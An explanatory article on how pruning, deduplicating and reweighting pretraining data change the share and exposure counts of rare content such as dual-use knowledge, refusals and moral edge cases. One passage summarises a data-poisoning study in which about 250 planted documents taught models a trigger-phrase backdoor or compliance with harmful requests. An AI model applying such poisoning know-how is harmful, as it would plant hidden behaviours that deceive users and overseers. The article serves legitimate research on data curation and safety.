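# How pruning and deduplicating pretraining data change rare safety-relevant behaviors in language models

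## What data curation does and which rare behaviors are at stake

Large language models learn from text that developers collect mostly from the web. Developers discard most of this text before training. They delete copies, drop pages that look like spam or noise, score the rest for quality, and sometimes remove whole topics. These steps are called data curation, and the remaining text is the pretraining corpus, on which the model first learns to predict language. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), an open project for comparing ways of selecting training text, started with 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text and kept 3.8 trillion, or about 1.6%.

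Developers choose most of these steps because they yield a more capable model with the same amount of compute. The web contains small amounts of text that matter for safety: technical detail that could help someone cause serious harm, examples of people declining a request, and moral situations where the right judgment depends on a small detail. A rule that discards 98% of the text could eliminate any one of these kinds of text or make it a larger share of what remains.

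### How a model learns from the corpus

Pretraining consists of one exercise, repeated trillions of times. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this guess with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the right token would have received a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss:

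L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the model's probability for that token given all the tokens before it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) puts the loss of blind guessing at about 10.8, or a probability of roughly 1 in 50,000 for each correct token. The paper's one-billion-parameter model reached 3.37, or about 1 in 29. Every token has equal weight in this average, so a kind of document that supplies a hundred-thousandth of the tokens supplies a hundred-thousandth of the terms in the sum. Curation changes that fraction whenever it changes what else is in the corpus.

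Pretraining produces a base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage gives the model a broad range of information and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. A base model continues text and does not yet act as an assistant. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both patterns occur on the web.

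Post-training makes the base model usable. Developers train it on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning), then reward outputs that people or automatic checks prefer (reinforcement learning). They also train it to refuse some requests. The effects of this training can be shallow. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that further training usually undoes existing safeguards on models with public weights within several hundred steps. This is one reason researchers have turned to the pretraining corpus.

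### From web page to training batch

Suppose a hospital publishes a page on how its staff keep an infection from spreading. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, saves the page as HTML, including its menus and cookie notices. The first step in curating it is text extraction, in which a program pulls out the readable sentences. When Li and colleagues replaced Common Crawl's ready-made text files with the output of better extractors, their models' average score across 22 benchmark tasks rose by at least 2.5 points.

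The next step is language and heuristic filtering. A small classifier estimates whether the page is in English. Simple rules then check for signs of junk, such as too many repeated lines, or fewer than two occurrences of common English words like "the" and "of". The hospital page should pass these checks, but a scanned table of drug doses might not.

Deduplication comes next. If fifty hospitals have posted the same leaflet, it keeps one copy. Copying on this scale is normal on the web. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) found that about half the documents in RedPajama, a widely used open corpus, were exact duplicates of another document.

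The surviving page then gets a quality score from the DCLM classifier, which was trained to recognize good text using instructions with answers and highly rated posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Li and colleagues kept the 10% of documents that scored highest. Whether the hospital page is kept therefore depends on how closely it resembles these examples, and only indirectly on its accuracy.

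Some developers also filter by topic. To keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model, O'Brien and colleagues compiled a list of technical terms. Their strictest filter dropped any document that contained two or more of them, which removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. "Pathogen" is on the list, so this filter could easily remove a page on infection control too. A less strict version sends flagged documents to a second classifier, which is meant to separate worrying documents from ordinary biology.

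The last step is mixing, in which developers decide how much web text, code, scientific writing and other material the model will train on, and how often each source repeats. A program then joins the documents, cuts them into sequences of fixed length and groups the sequences into batches, which the model processes together. Extra sources do not always improve the model. Adding Wikipedia, books and similar material to the finished DCLM corpus lowered the average benchmark score from 31.1 to 29.9.

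### How much disappears

Mohri and colleagues rebuilt the DCLM pipeline and measured how much of a random sample of about 670 million tokens each part keeps. Used alone, the English filter kept 28.2% of the tokens, the repetition filter 45.3% and the common-word filter 50.4%. All the heuristic filters together kept 13%. After deduplication and quality scoring, 2.1% remained.

The three single filters must often remove the same documents. If they acted independently, they would together leave 6.4% (0.282 × 0.453 × 0.504), but the full heuristic stage, which contains all three and several more, leaves twice that. A page in Finnish, for example, fails both the English test and the common-word test. To find out how much of a rare kind of text survives, researchers therefore have to run that kind of text through the whole pipeline and count what remains, because they can't calculate it from the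 separate filters' overall rates.

The 2.1% is slightly higher than the 1.6% implied by the original DCLM figures. Mohri and colleagues expect a small sample to contain fewer duplicates than the whole crawl, so deduplication would remove less of it. The 1.6% is therefore probably closer to what happens at full scale.

Li and colleagues chose to keep the top 10% of documents based on benchmark scores. Keeping 10% gave an average of 41.0 across 22 tasks, compared with 39.8 for 15% and 38.7 for 20%. The project's full set of 53 tests covers areas such as question answering, mathematics and common sense. Li and colleagues list safety among the areas into which others should extend the project.

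### What a developer now discloses

Developers have long disclosed little about their pretraining data. Elazar and colleagues observed in 2023 that the makers of large corpora typically documented how they built them but not what was in them, and that companies such as OpenAI and Google shared even less. By 2025 several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists this lack of public information as a main gap in the evidence.

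Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the ordinary steps in much more detail. To train Beam, a large model with public weights, the company began with 245 billion web pages, and removing exact copies left 97 billion documents. It then sorted these by subject and processed each subject separately. The table shows how many trillions of tokens remained after each step. It excludes pages in other languages, which the company also processed separately. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

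| Subject | After removing exact copies | After removing near-copies | After heuristic filters | After quality classifiers | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 35% |
| Code | 2.42 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 19% |
| STEM | 6.91 | 3.99 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 33% |
| Other English | 100.8 | 47.0 | 14.9 | 6.7 | 7% |
| Total | 111.0 | 52.7 | 19.5 | 9.7 | 9% |

Mathematical pages were about five times as likely to be kept as ordinary English ones because the company deliberately wrote less strict rules for technical subjects. It had tested a standard set of heuristic filters on the technical web text in its final corpus and found that they would have deleted 80–88% of it. Developers can protect a rare kind of text if they know it is valuable and measure what the filters do to it.

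Repeating some documents more than others is a second form of selection. The final corpus held 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, but Beam trained on 23.8 trillion because many documents appeared more than once. Code appeared 2.3 times on average and English web text 1.5 times, with the best-scoring pages repeated up to about twice.

Reflection AI also faced the problem of telling quality from subject matter. It built a small test of deliberately difficult documents, including well-written pages on taboo subjects, and measured how well several quality classifiers separated good documents from bad. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, the DCLM classifier scored 0.65, FineWeb-Edu scored 0.52, and the company's own classifier scored 0.91. These scores cover the whole test, not just the taboo pages, but they suggest that two widely used classifiers perform poorly on difficult cases.

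The disclosure covers safety in far less detail, with only one paragraph on safety filtering in pretraining. It mentions removing duplicates to limit memorization, filtering out sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" content, and removing personal information. It gives no amounts, and it leaves filters for individual harms to future training runs.

### Three kinds of rare content

Dual-use knowledge has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm. For example, knowledge of how viruses enter human cells is useful for vaccines and gene therapy, but also for weapons. Developers usually call dual-use knowledge "dangerous knowledge" when its potential for harm is especially high.

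Refusals are texts in which someone declines a request, often with a reason. Examples include a pharmacist's explanation of why she will not sell a medicine without a prescription and a saved conversation in which a chatbot turns a user down. A finished model learns to refuse mainly in post-training. Reflection AI, for example, taught Beam to refuse using a separate safety-trained copy of the model, and safety examples made up 1.6% of that copy's fine-tuning data. In the company's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Whether refusals in the pretraining data make post-training for refusal easier is a separate question.

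Moral edge cases are situations in which a small detail changes the right judgment. Taking a bicycle from a neighbor's garage is theft, unless the neighbor asked you to bring it over. Most text about bicycles and garages doesn't help a model learn this distinction. The useful documents contain the detail and show that it matters.

The three kinds differ in whether a model mainly has to learn knowledge, a disposition, or both. Knowledge is what a model can say, such as the temperature at which chocolate melts. A disposition is what it tends to do, such as ending its answers with a joke. Dual-use content mostly involves knowledge, and refusals mostly involve disposition. Moral edge cases involve both, because a model has to recognize the morally relevant detail and act on it.

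O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise facts than on tendencies such as rudeness. They argue that precise facts come from a small subset of documents, so deleting those documents can leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge. A tendency needs no precise facts, and a model may learn it from almost anywhere in the data. They proposed this after seeing the results, to explain why their own filter suppressed knowledge of biology while two other teams found that removing toxic text sometimes left the final model easier to attack. The idea fits those results, all from models of 6.9 billion parameters or fewer, but none of the experiments was designed to test it.

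*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "topical" text, which discusses something harmful, from "toxic" text, which does the harm or encourages it. An article on why some people believe the Earth is flat is topical. A page that tries to convert readers to that belief would be toxic under the paper's definition, which includes pseudoscientific indoctrination. Topical and toxic documents can share nearly all their vocabulary, so filtering by a word list cannot separate them.

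None of the rules for extraction, deduplication or quality scoring refers to safety, so any change they make to the share of these rare kinds of text is a side effect. Mendu and colleagues offer a first indication of whether that share rises or falls. They had a language model label a million pages each from raw Common Crawl and two filtered corpora, C4 and FineWeb. Topical pages made up 3.4% of the raw crawl, 6.8% of C4 and 10.6% of FineWeb. The filtered corpora contain fewer shopping pages and more news, health and law, which would explain the rise.

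Toxic pages did not follow this pattern. They made up 4.1% of the crawl, 2.1% of C4 and 3.9% of FineWeb. FineWeb's total was close to the crawl's, but the share of toxic sexual content fell from 2.2% to 0.9%, while the share of content encouraging self-harm, extreme dieting and similar behavior rose from 0.9% to 1.6%. The labels are imperfect (on pages that experts had checked, the labeling model caught 79% of the toxic ones), and comparing finished corpora cannot show which curation step caused a difference. Because these figures are shares and FineWeb is much smaller than the crawl it came from, a type of page can triple its share in FineWeb even if most of its documents were removed.

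## How selection changes the share and number of rare documents

A type of document makes up a larger share of a collection after curation if it is kept at a higher rate than documents overall. Suppose recipes make up 2% of a collection, and a filter keeps 30% of the recipes but only 10% of all documents. Out of every 1,000 documents, 20 are recipes, and the filter keeps 100 documents, including 6 recipes. The recipes' share triples to 6%, even though their number falls from 20 to 6.

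In general, if a class of documents has share q before a curation step and retention rate r, and the step's overall retention rate is R, the new share is:

q′ = q · r / R

The share rises when r is greater than R and falls when r is smaller. Since R is the average of the classes' retention rates, weighted by their shares, a step that raises one class's share must lower another's.

Reflection AI discarded about two thirds of its mathematical web text, but mathematics still rose from 0.8% to 3.1% of the total because the company discarded a much larger share of everything else.

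Dividing a class's new share by its old one gives r/R, the class's survival rate relative to the average. For example, the rise that Mendu and colleagues found in the share of pages encouraging self-harm and similar behavior suggests that these pages survived FineWeb's filters about 1.8 times as often as the average page. If 5% of all pages survived, about 9% of these did, so the filters still removed about 91% of them.

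When several steps run in sequence, their r/R ratios multiply. Each r must be the retention rate among the documents that reach that step, because an earlier filter may already have removed documents that a later one would reject.

### From share to exposures

Developers usually decide in advance how much text a model will train on. If the corpus is smaller than this budget, the training program goes through it more than once. With a budget of T documents, counting repeats, the model's exposures to a class are:

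exposures = T · q · r / R

The number of exposures to the class during training is the number of distinct documents left in it, N·q·r for a collection of N documents, multiplied by the number of times each one appears, T/(N·R). Deleting documents can lower the first number while raising the second. In the recipe example, 70% fewer distinct recipes remain, but each appears ten times as often, so the model's exposures to recipes triple.

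The result depends on the fixed budget. If a developer trains once on whatever remains, exposures equal N·q·r, and deletion can only reduce them.

### Unique documents and copied documents

Two classes of documents can start with the same share of a collection and end with very different shares. For example, a collection of 1,000,000 documents might contain 200 class A documents, all different, and 200 class B documents, made up of 10 texts that each appear 20 times. Deduplication keeps all of class A, one copy of each class B text, and half of the other 999,600 documents. The developer then keeps a random 10% of what is left. The training budget is 1,000,000 documents in every row of the table, and the last row gives averages.

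| Stage | Corpus | A: documents | A: share | A: exposures | B: documents | B: share | B: exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.02% | 200 | 200 | 0.02% | 200 |
| After deduplication | 500,010 | 200 | 0.04% | 400 | 10 | 0.002% | 20 |
| After keeping 10% at random | about 50,000 | 20 | 0.04% | 400 | 1 | 0.002% | 20 |

Deduplication roughly doubles A's share because it removes none of A's documents (r = 1) but about half of the corpus (R ≈ 0.5). It cuts B's share to about a tenth because it keeps only one in 20 of B's documents (r = 0.05).

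Random selection keeps every class at the same rate, so on average it doesn't change the shares. The average is misleading for class B because that class has only 10 documents. Each has a 90% chance of being removed, so the chance of losing all of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For class A, the chance is 0.9²⁰⁰, which is less than one in a billion. The chance that exactly one class B document survives is 39%. In that case, training would make about 20 passes over the small corpus, and the model would train on that one document 20 times instead of on 10 documents twice each.

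The order of the steps also matters, because deduplicating first removes the extra copies that make a text more likely to survive random sampling. If the developer takes the random 10% first, each B text has 20 copies that might be kept, and the probability that at least one is kept is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Deduplicating afterwards would leave about nine of the ten texts.

### Reweighting the documents that survive

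Survey statisticians often work with samples that favor some groups. If a pollster interviews one in 10 city residents and one in 100 farmers, each farmer's answer has to stand for 100 people and each city resident's for 10. The probability that a given person or document enters the sample is its inclusion probability, π. In 1952 Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson proposed giving each sampled unit a weight of 1/π. In the notation of *Unequal probability sampling*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, their estimate of a total is:

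Ŷ = Σ yₖ / πₖ

Here yₖ is the quantity of interest for unit k, and the sum is over the sampled units. The estimate is unbiased because unit k is sampled with probability πₖ and adds yₖ/πₖ when sampled, so its expected contribution is yₖ.

Training loss is also a sum over documents, so a developer could multiply each surviving document's loss by 1/π, or repeat the document 1/π times, and the model would on average train on the original mix. Each text in class B appeared 20 times before deduplication, so a weight of 20 would restore its original frequency, provided the developer recorded the number of copies.

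When a class is tiny, a weighted count that is correct on average can still be far off in a single sample. After the random cut to 10%, each remaining document has a weight of 10. The true number of B documents is 10, but the weighted count is 0 in 35% of cases, 10 in 39%, and 20 or more in the rest.

Weighting cannot restore a class of documents whose inclusion probability is zero. If a word list removes every document that contains a certain term, there are none left to weight, and the inverse-probability weight, 1/0, is undefined. This is common in curation because a word list or a classifier with a fixed cutoff gives the same result for a document every time, so each document's inclusion probability is either 0 or 1.

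Reweighting a class of documents can restore its share of the data without restoring the kinds of document that a filter removed from it. Suppose a quality classifier keeps 5% of pages about drug doses, all of them in ordinary prose, and rejects every page that consists of a table. Giving the kept pages a weight of 20 restores the topic's original share, but the model is still never trained on a dosing table. A developer could avoid this by keeping a random 1% of rejected documents. Each of these would have a known inclusion probability and a weight of 100, and the developer could also inspect the sample to see what the filter removes.

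### Why a single example can matter

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a mathematical argument that examples from classes with only one or two members matter a great deal in aggregate. The argument concerns classification, where a learner sees labeled examples and has to label new ones. The data consist of a few common subpopulations and a great many rare ones, such as birds of a given species photographed from a given angle. The learner doesn't know in advance how common each subpopulation is, and it often can't work out the right label for one until it has seen an example from it.

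In a dataset of n examples, many subpopulations will appear exactly once. Feldman divides these into two types. "Atypical" subpopulations have a frequency of around 1/n, so they will probably appear again, and memorizing the example will help the learner. "Outliers" are so rare that memorizing them is almost useless. The learner can't distinguish the two types from a single example, so to benefit from the atypical examples it has to memorize the outliers as well.

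Feldman then calculates the cost of failing to do so:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ · (expected number of single examples the learner gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E is the average over the possible frequencies. The chance of seeing a subpopulation exactly once among n examples is proportional to α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹. The ratio τ₁ is therefore the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear once, which is the share of future data that each forgotten example would have helped with, on average.

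Feldman works this out for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. Each of these the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its error rate, where n is the number of examples. That is about five times as much as missing the rarest subpopulation adds. With ten possible labels, a learner that fits none of them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner's, which is about 15%.

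In this model, deleting a single example before training does the same damage as failing to memorize it, because nothing else in the data supplies the label. The result depends heavily on that assumption, since the loss is smaller if the learner can infer the label from related documents. The argument also assumes that all members of a subpopulation share a label and that learning one of them helps with the others.

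Feldman shows that even when some examples are mislabeled, a learner should memorize the only example of a subpopulation as long as its label is more likely to be right than any alternative. The benefit shrinks as the learner's confidence in the label falls. If the subpopulation has many other examples, the learner can infer the right label from those and should ignore a mislabeled one.

In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) extended the argument from predicting labels to a simplified version of the token prediction that language models do. They proved that any learner close to the best possible accuracy must store nearly all the information in many of the examples it sees only once, including details that turn out to be irrelevant. The learner can't tell from one example which details matter. The proofs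 assume that subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for natural language.

Neither theory offers a way to recognize a valuable rare document. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this research, criticizes existing work for treating valid but unusual examples and noise as the same thing. A carefully described moral edge case and a page garbled by a faulty scanner may each be the only one of their kind, so a curation rule based only on rarity would keep both or delete both. Feldman's measure of error also gives equal credit for every correct prediction, so it can't be used to identify knowledge that a developer would prefer the model not to have.

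### How many exposures a model needs

In Feldman's model, one example can be enough to learn a subpopulation, but language models usually need more. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence of this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

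In Kandpal and colleagues' study, people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare facts don't simply make harder questions. The researchers also ran an ablation in which they chose trivia questions across the whole range of document counts, deleted every relevant document from the C4 corpus, and trained a new model with 4.8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on questions that had few, because the original model couldn't answer those either. Removing a rare kind of document may have no visible effect if the model wouldn't have learned from it anyway.

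The ablation removed about 30% of C4, and the new model trained for 30% fewer steps, so it did not have the fixed budget assumed above. The document counts also overstate exposures, because when the researchers read a sample of 300 "relevant" documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question.

Later experiments used invented facts to count exposures exactly. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, wrote biographies of 20,000 imaginary people, mixed them into a billion tokens of educational web text, and varied how often each person appeared, from once to 256 times. Their model, tiny by current standards at about 40 million parameters, rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% as exposures increased from about 10 to 100.

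Models with 360 million parameters needed more exposures in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026). Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about invented facts rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and leveled off at around 1,000. The two studies suggest that there is no universal number of exposures after which a model knows a fact. They do not show that larger models learn more slowly, because they used different facts and tests.

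Training loss can miss these differences. Lu and Zhang trained the same model with standard arithmetic and with a 4-bit format. The 4-bit model's loss on web text was about 2% higher, but it needed 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall. Loss is an average over tokens, and common facts supply most of the tokens. In their data, the most frequent ninth of the people accounted for half of the biographies, so a model could fail on most of the rare people with little effect on the average. Loss could also miss the harm that a curation step does to rare knowledge.

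### Count or share?

None of these results shows whether a model responds to the number of exposures or to their share of the training data. In a single training run, the number of exposures is the share multiplied by the length of the run, so the two rise together, and separating their effects requires runs of different lengths.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. In every case 250 documents were enough to teach the behavior, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents supplied 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could have hidden an effect of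 dilution, but halving or doubling the amount of ordinary text for the two smallest model sizes made little difference. The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, where the planted behavior was complying with harmful requests.

Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in *LongTail-Swap*, which tested whether small models could tell correct uses of rare words from incorrect ones. The models had trained on either 10 million or 100 million words. For words that appeared equally often in both corpora, models trained on the larger corpus did better on average, even though those words made up one-tenth as large a share of it. The extra text presumably taught the models more about language in general, which helped them use the few examples they had.

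In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text and trained models with 70 million parameters on the mixture. The models learned almost none of the biographies when these made up 25% of the tokens or less, and accuracy began to climb above 30%. At a 20% share, accuracy stayed near zero even when the researchers extended training until the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

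Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited space in the model. Suppose a model can store M bits. Using one more bit for a fact lowers the loss in proportion to how often the fact comes up. Using it for general web text lowers the loss by an amount that shrinks as the model grows, roughly as 1/M^(α+1), where α describes how quickly larger models improve on web text. A model that minimizes its loss will store the fact only if the fact's frequency f is above a threshold:

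f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

The researchers measured an exponent of 1.15, close to their prediction of 1.28. At the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They saw similar sudden jumps when they taught models to calculate the slope of a line, so the effect is not limited to facts. They expect the jumps to be less visible in natural collections, where different pieces of knowledge have different thresholds.

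The two results conflict less when the share is calculated separately for each thing the model has to learn. Gu and colleagues' biographies made up a fifth of the data, but there were hundreds of thousands of them, so each biography's share was far smaller. All of Souly and colleagues' documents taught the same behavior. The table compares the shares per biography or per planted behavior, calculated from the corpus sizes.

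| Experiment | Parameters | Exposures | Tokens per million | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Zhang | about 40 million | 10 | 0.6 | about 20% recall |
| Lu and Zhang | about 40 million | 100 | 6 | about 80% recall |
| Gu and colleagues | 70 million | 3,000 | 0.6 | almost nothing learned |
| Gu and colleagues | 410 million | 200 | 0.16 | almost nothing learned |
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million | 250 | 35 | behavior learned |
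| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | 250 | 1.6 | behavior learned |

Souly and colleagues may have worked entirely above the threshold share, where the number of documents determines whether a model learns a behavior. Even their most diluted planted behavior made up a larger share of the training data than the biographies that Gu and colleagues' models failed to learn, and the model that learned it was far larger, which should lower the threshold. This is only a plausible reading, since a biography and a trigger phrase are very different things to learn.

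Two studies disagree at the same share of 0.6 tokens per million. Lu and Zhang's smaller model learned some facts after 10 exposures, while Gu and colleagues' larger one learned almost nothing after 3,000. Lu and Zhang used an easier test, checking only the first token of each answer. Their run was also much shorter, so web text had less time to compete for the model's capacity.

Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, offer a simple theory in which the length of the run matters in this way. Each exposure moves a memory closer to full strength, and every training step weakens it slightly. If d is the fraction lost per step and β is the average fraction of the remaining gap that exposures close per step, the expected strength after n steps is:

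strength = β/(d + β) · [1 − (1 − d − β)ⁿ]

Early in training, while forgetting is still negligible, the strength is approximately 1 − e^(−nβ). Since nβ is proportional to the number of exposures so far, the strength depends on that number. Late in training, the term in brackets approaches 1 and the strength settles at β/(d + β), which depends on the frequency of exposures, not their number. A memory levels off at half strength if β equals d, and at 9% if β is a tenth of d.

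The same theory predicts that timing matters, and Gao and colleagues confirmed this in a very small network trained on artificial labels, not language. They gave the network identical examples in different orders, under conditions of strong forgetting. Moving the extra repetitions of certain examples from early to late in training raised the network's final average probability of the right answer on those examples from 0.42 to 0.72, but lowered its score on everything else from 0.51 to 0.14.

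There is evidence of a similar process in real language models. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted invented passages into the training data of the open 7-billion-parameter model OLMo. Each exposure raised the probability the model assigned to the facts, but the gain then faded. The researchers infer that beyond some gap between exposures, the model forgets each one before the next. They estimated that gap by extrapolating the forgetting curves and did not observe it directly. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models that continued pretraining on documents about rarely mentioned entities made small, brief gains and never learned about some of the entities.

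Share matters for a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a controlled fraction of the training text and found that the increase in the models' error at predicting clean text grew approximately as a power of that fraction. A narrow behavior tied to an unusual phrase may not depend on share in this way, because almost no other documents contain the phrase and could teach the model a different response. Share could matter more for refusals and moral judgments, which arise in ordinary situations where other documents do teach different responses. None of these experiments tested that.

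Curation can therefore help or harm a rare class, depending on whether its documents all teach the same thing or different things. In the example above, keeping a random 10% of the documents left class A with the same 400 exposures. If all of A's documents teach the same lesson, such as how to decline a request politely, the model has roughly as many chances to learn it as before. If each document contains a different fact, the model goes from seeing 200 facts twice each to seeing about 20 facts 20 times each. In Lu and Zhang's measurements, two exposures are rarely enough to learn a fact and 20 sometimes are, so the model might learn more facts in total even with 90% of them deleted.

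Gu and colleagues observed this kind of gain. They deleted half of the biographies at random while holding the total share of biographies fixed, and accuracy for a model with 410 million parameters rose from near zero to 37%. When they kept 62.5% of the biographies instead, accuracy was near zero. However, their training text varied the wording of each biography. A developer who repeats the same few surviving documents may gain less, since Chang and colleagues found that models forget facts faster after seeing exact copies than paraphrases.

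## Removing copied and near-copied text

In the example of classes A and B, every copy of a text was identical. Copies on the web are harder to find because many differ slightly. One site adds a date, another changes a company's name, and a third quotes only two paragraphs. Developers therefore combine several methods.

### Exact copies and repeated passages

Hashing finds identical texts. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, which is always the same for identical texts and almost never the same for different ones. A program can then delete any text whose code has already appeared, without comparing texts in pairs. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic websites, used hashing to reduce 786 million documents from repeated crawls to 111 million distinct texts.

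Changing a single character produces a different code, so some developers simplify the text first. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) converted paragraphs to lower case, removed punctuation and accents, and replaced numbers with a placeholder before hashing them. They found that duplicated paragraphs made up 70% of a crawl's text. The placeholder helps the program match notices that differ only in their dates, but it also makes "take 2 tablets" and "take 8 tablets" identical. If the rest of the two paragraphs matches, the program can delete one of them, along with its dose.

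Some repeated passages appear in documents that are otherwise different. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found these with a suffix array. They joined the corpus into one string and sorted every position by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", this gives a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana, so the two places where "ana" begins are next to each other. A program can then find every repeat by comparing neighboring entries. They removed repeats of at least 50 tokens and left the rest of each document in place. Such repeats covered 7.18% of the tokens in C4, where one 61-word sentence advertising wedding designs appeared 61,036 times.

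### Near-copies

MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997, finds documents that are almost the same. The program first breaks each document into overlapping runs of words, called shingles. With five-word shingles, a 300-word leaflet has 296 of them. The similarity of two documents is the Jaccard index, the number of shingles they share divided by the number that appear in either:

s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

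Suppose two 300-word leaflets differ in one word near the middle. That word is part of five of the 296 five-word shingles in each leaflet, so the leaflets share 291 of 301 distinct shingles, and their Jaccard similarity s is 0.97.

Calculating s for every pair in a corpus of billions of documents would take too long, so MinHash estimates it from short signatures. A hash function gives each shingle an effectively random number, and the program records only the smallest number in each document. The smallest number across both documents is equally likely to belong to any of their shingles, and the two recorded numbers match only if that shingle is in both documents. The chance of a match is therefore s. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a signature, and the fraction of numbers that match between two signatures estimates s.

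The program then cuts the signature into b bands of k numbers and treats two documents as duplicates if they agree on every number in at least one band. The chance of agreeing on a whole band is sᵏ, so the chance of a match is:

P(match) = 1 − (1 − sᵏ)ᵇ

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used 14 bands of 8 hashes. Two documents with a similarity of 0.8 have a 0.8⁸, or about 17%, chance of matching on a given band. The chance that they match on none of the 14 is 0.832¹⁴, or about 8%, so the program catches 92% of such pairs. It catches 56% of pairs at a similarity of 0.7 and 98.8% at 0.85. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20, which gives a sharper cutoff (30% at 0.7 and over 99% at 0.8) but requires 9,000 hashes per document instead of 112.

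Short texts are harder to match. Changing one word in the middle of a 30-word message lowers the similarity s between the two versions to 0.68, and FineWeb's settings would detect such a pair only 47% of the time. Paraphrases and translations share few shingles or none, so MinHash misses them.

### Choosing the survivor

The program then groups the matches into clusters. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C don't match each other. Large sets of near-identical short messages are therefore easier to catch than single pairs, because each copy needs to match only one other member. Most clusters are small. Lee and colleagues found 1.8 million clusters in C4 that were pairs, but also one with 250,933 documents.

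FineWeb keeps one document from each cluster at random. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) instead kept the most recently crawled copy, which skewed the corpus towards recent pages. Fewer than 20% of pages collected around 2020 remained after deduplication. The newest copy is probably the best one to keep when a page gives a crisis line's telephone number.

Random choice is riskier when the small difference between two documents matters. For example, two 300-word versions of the bicycle story might differ by only a word or two, with the neighbor asking for the bicycle in one but not in the other. MinHash will almost certainly match them and delete one, so the training data loses the contrast that makes the story a moral edge case. This follows from the formula, but none of these teams measured how many such pairs they lost.

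### Memorization

Later projects cite experiments by Lee and colleagues as evidence for deduplication. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 and on two deduplicated versions of it, one made with MinHash and the other by removing repeated substrings. Each model then wrote 100,000 texts without a prompt. They counted a token as memorized if it was part of a 50-token string that appeared word for word in the training data. After one pass through the data, memorized tokens made up 1.93% of the output from the model trained on the original C4, 0.19% with MinHash and 0.14% with substring removal. Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting new text.

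In its summary of earlier research, *Merlin* (2026) reports that memorization rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, and that a near-copy contributes about 0.8 times as much as an exact copy.

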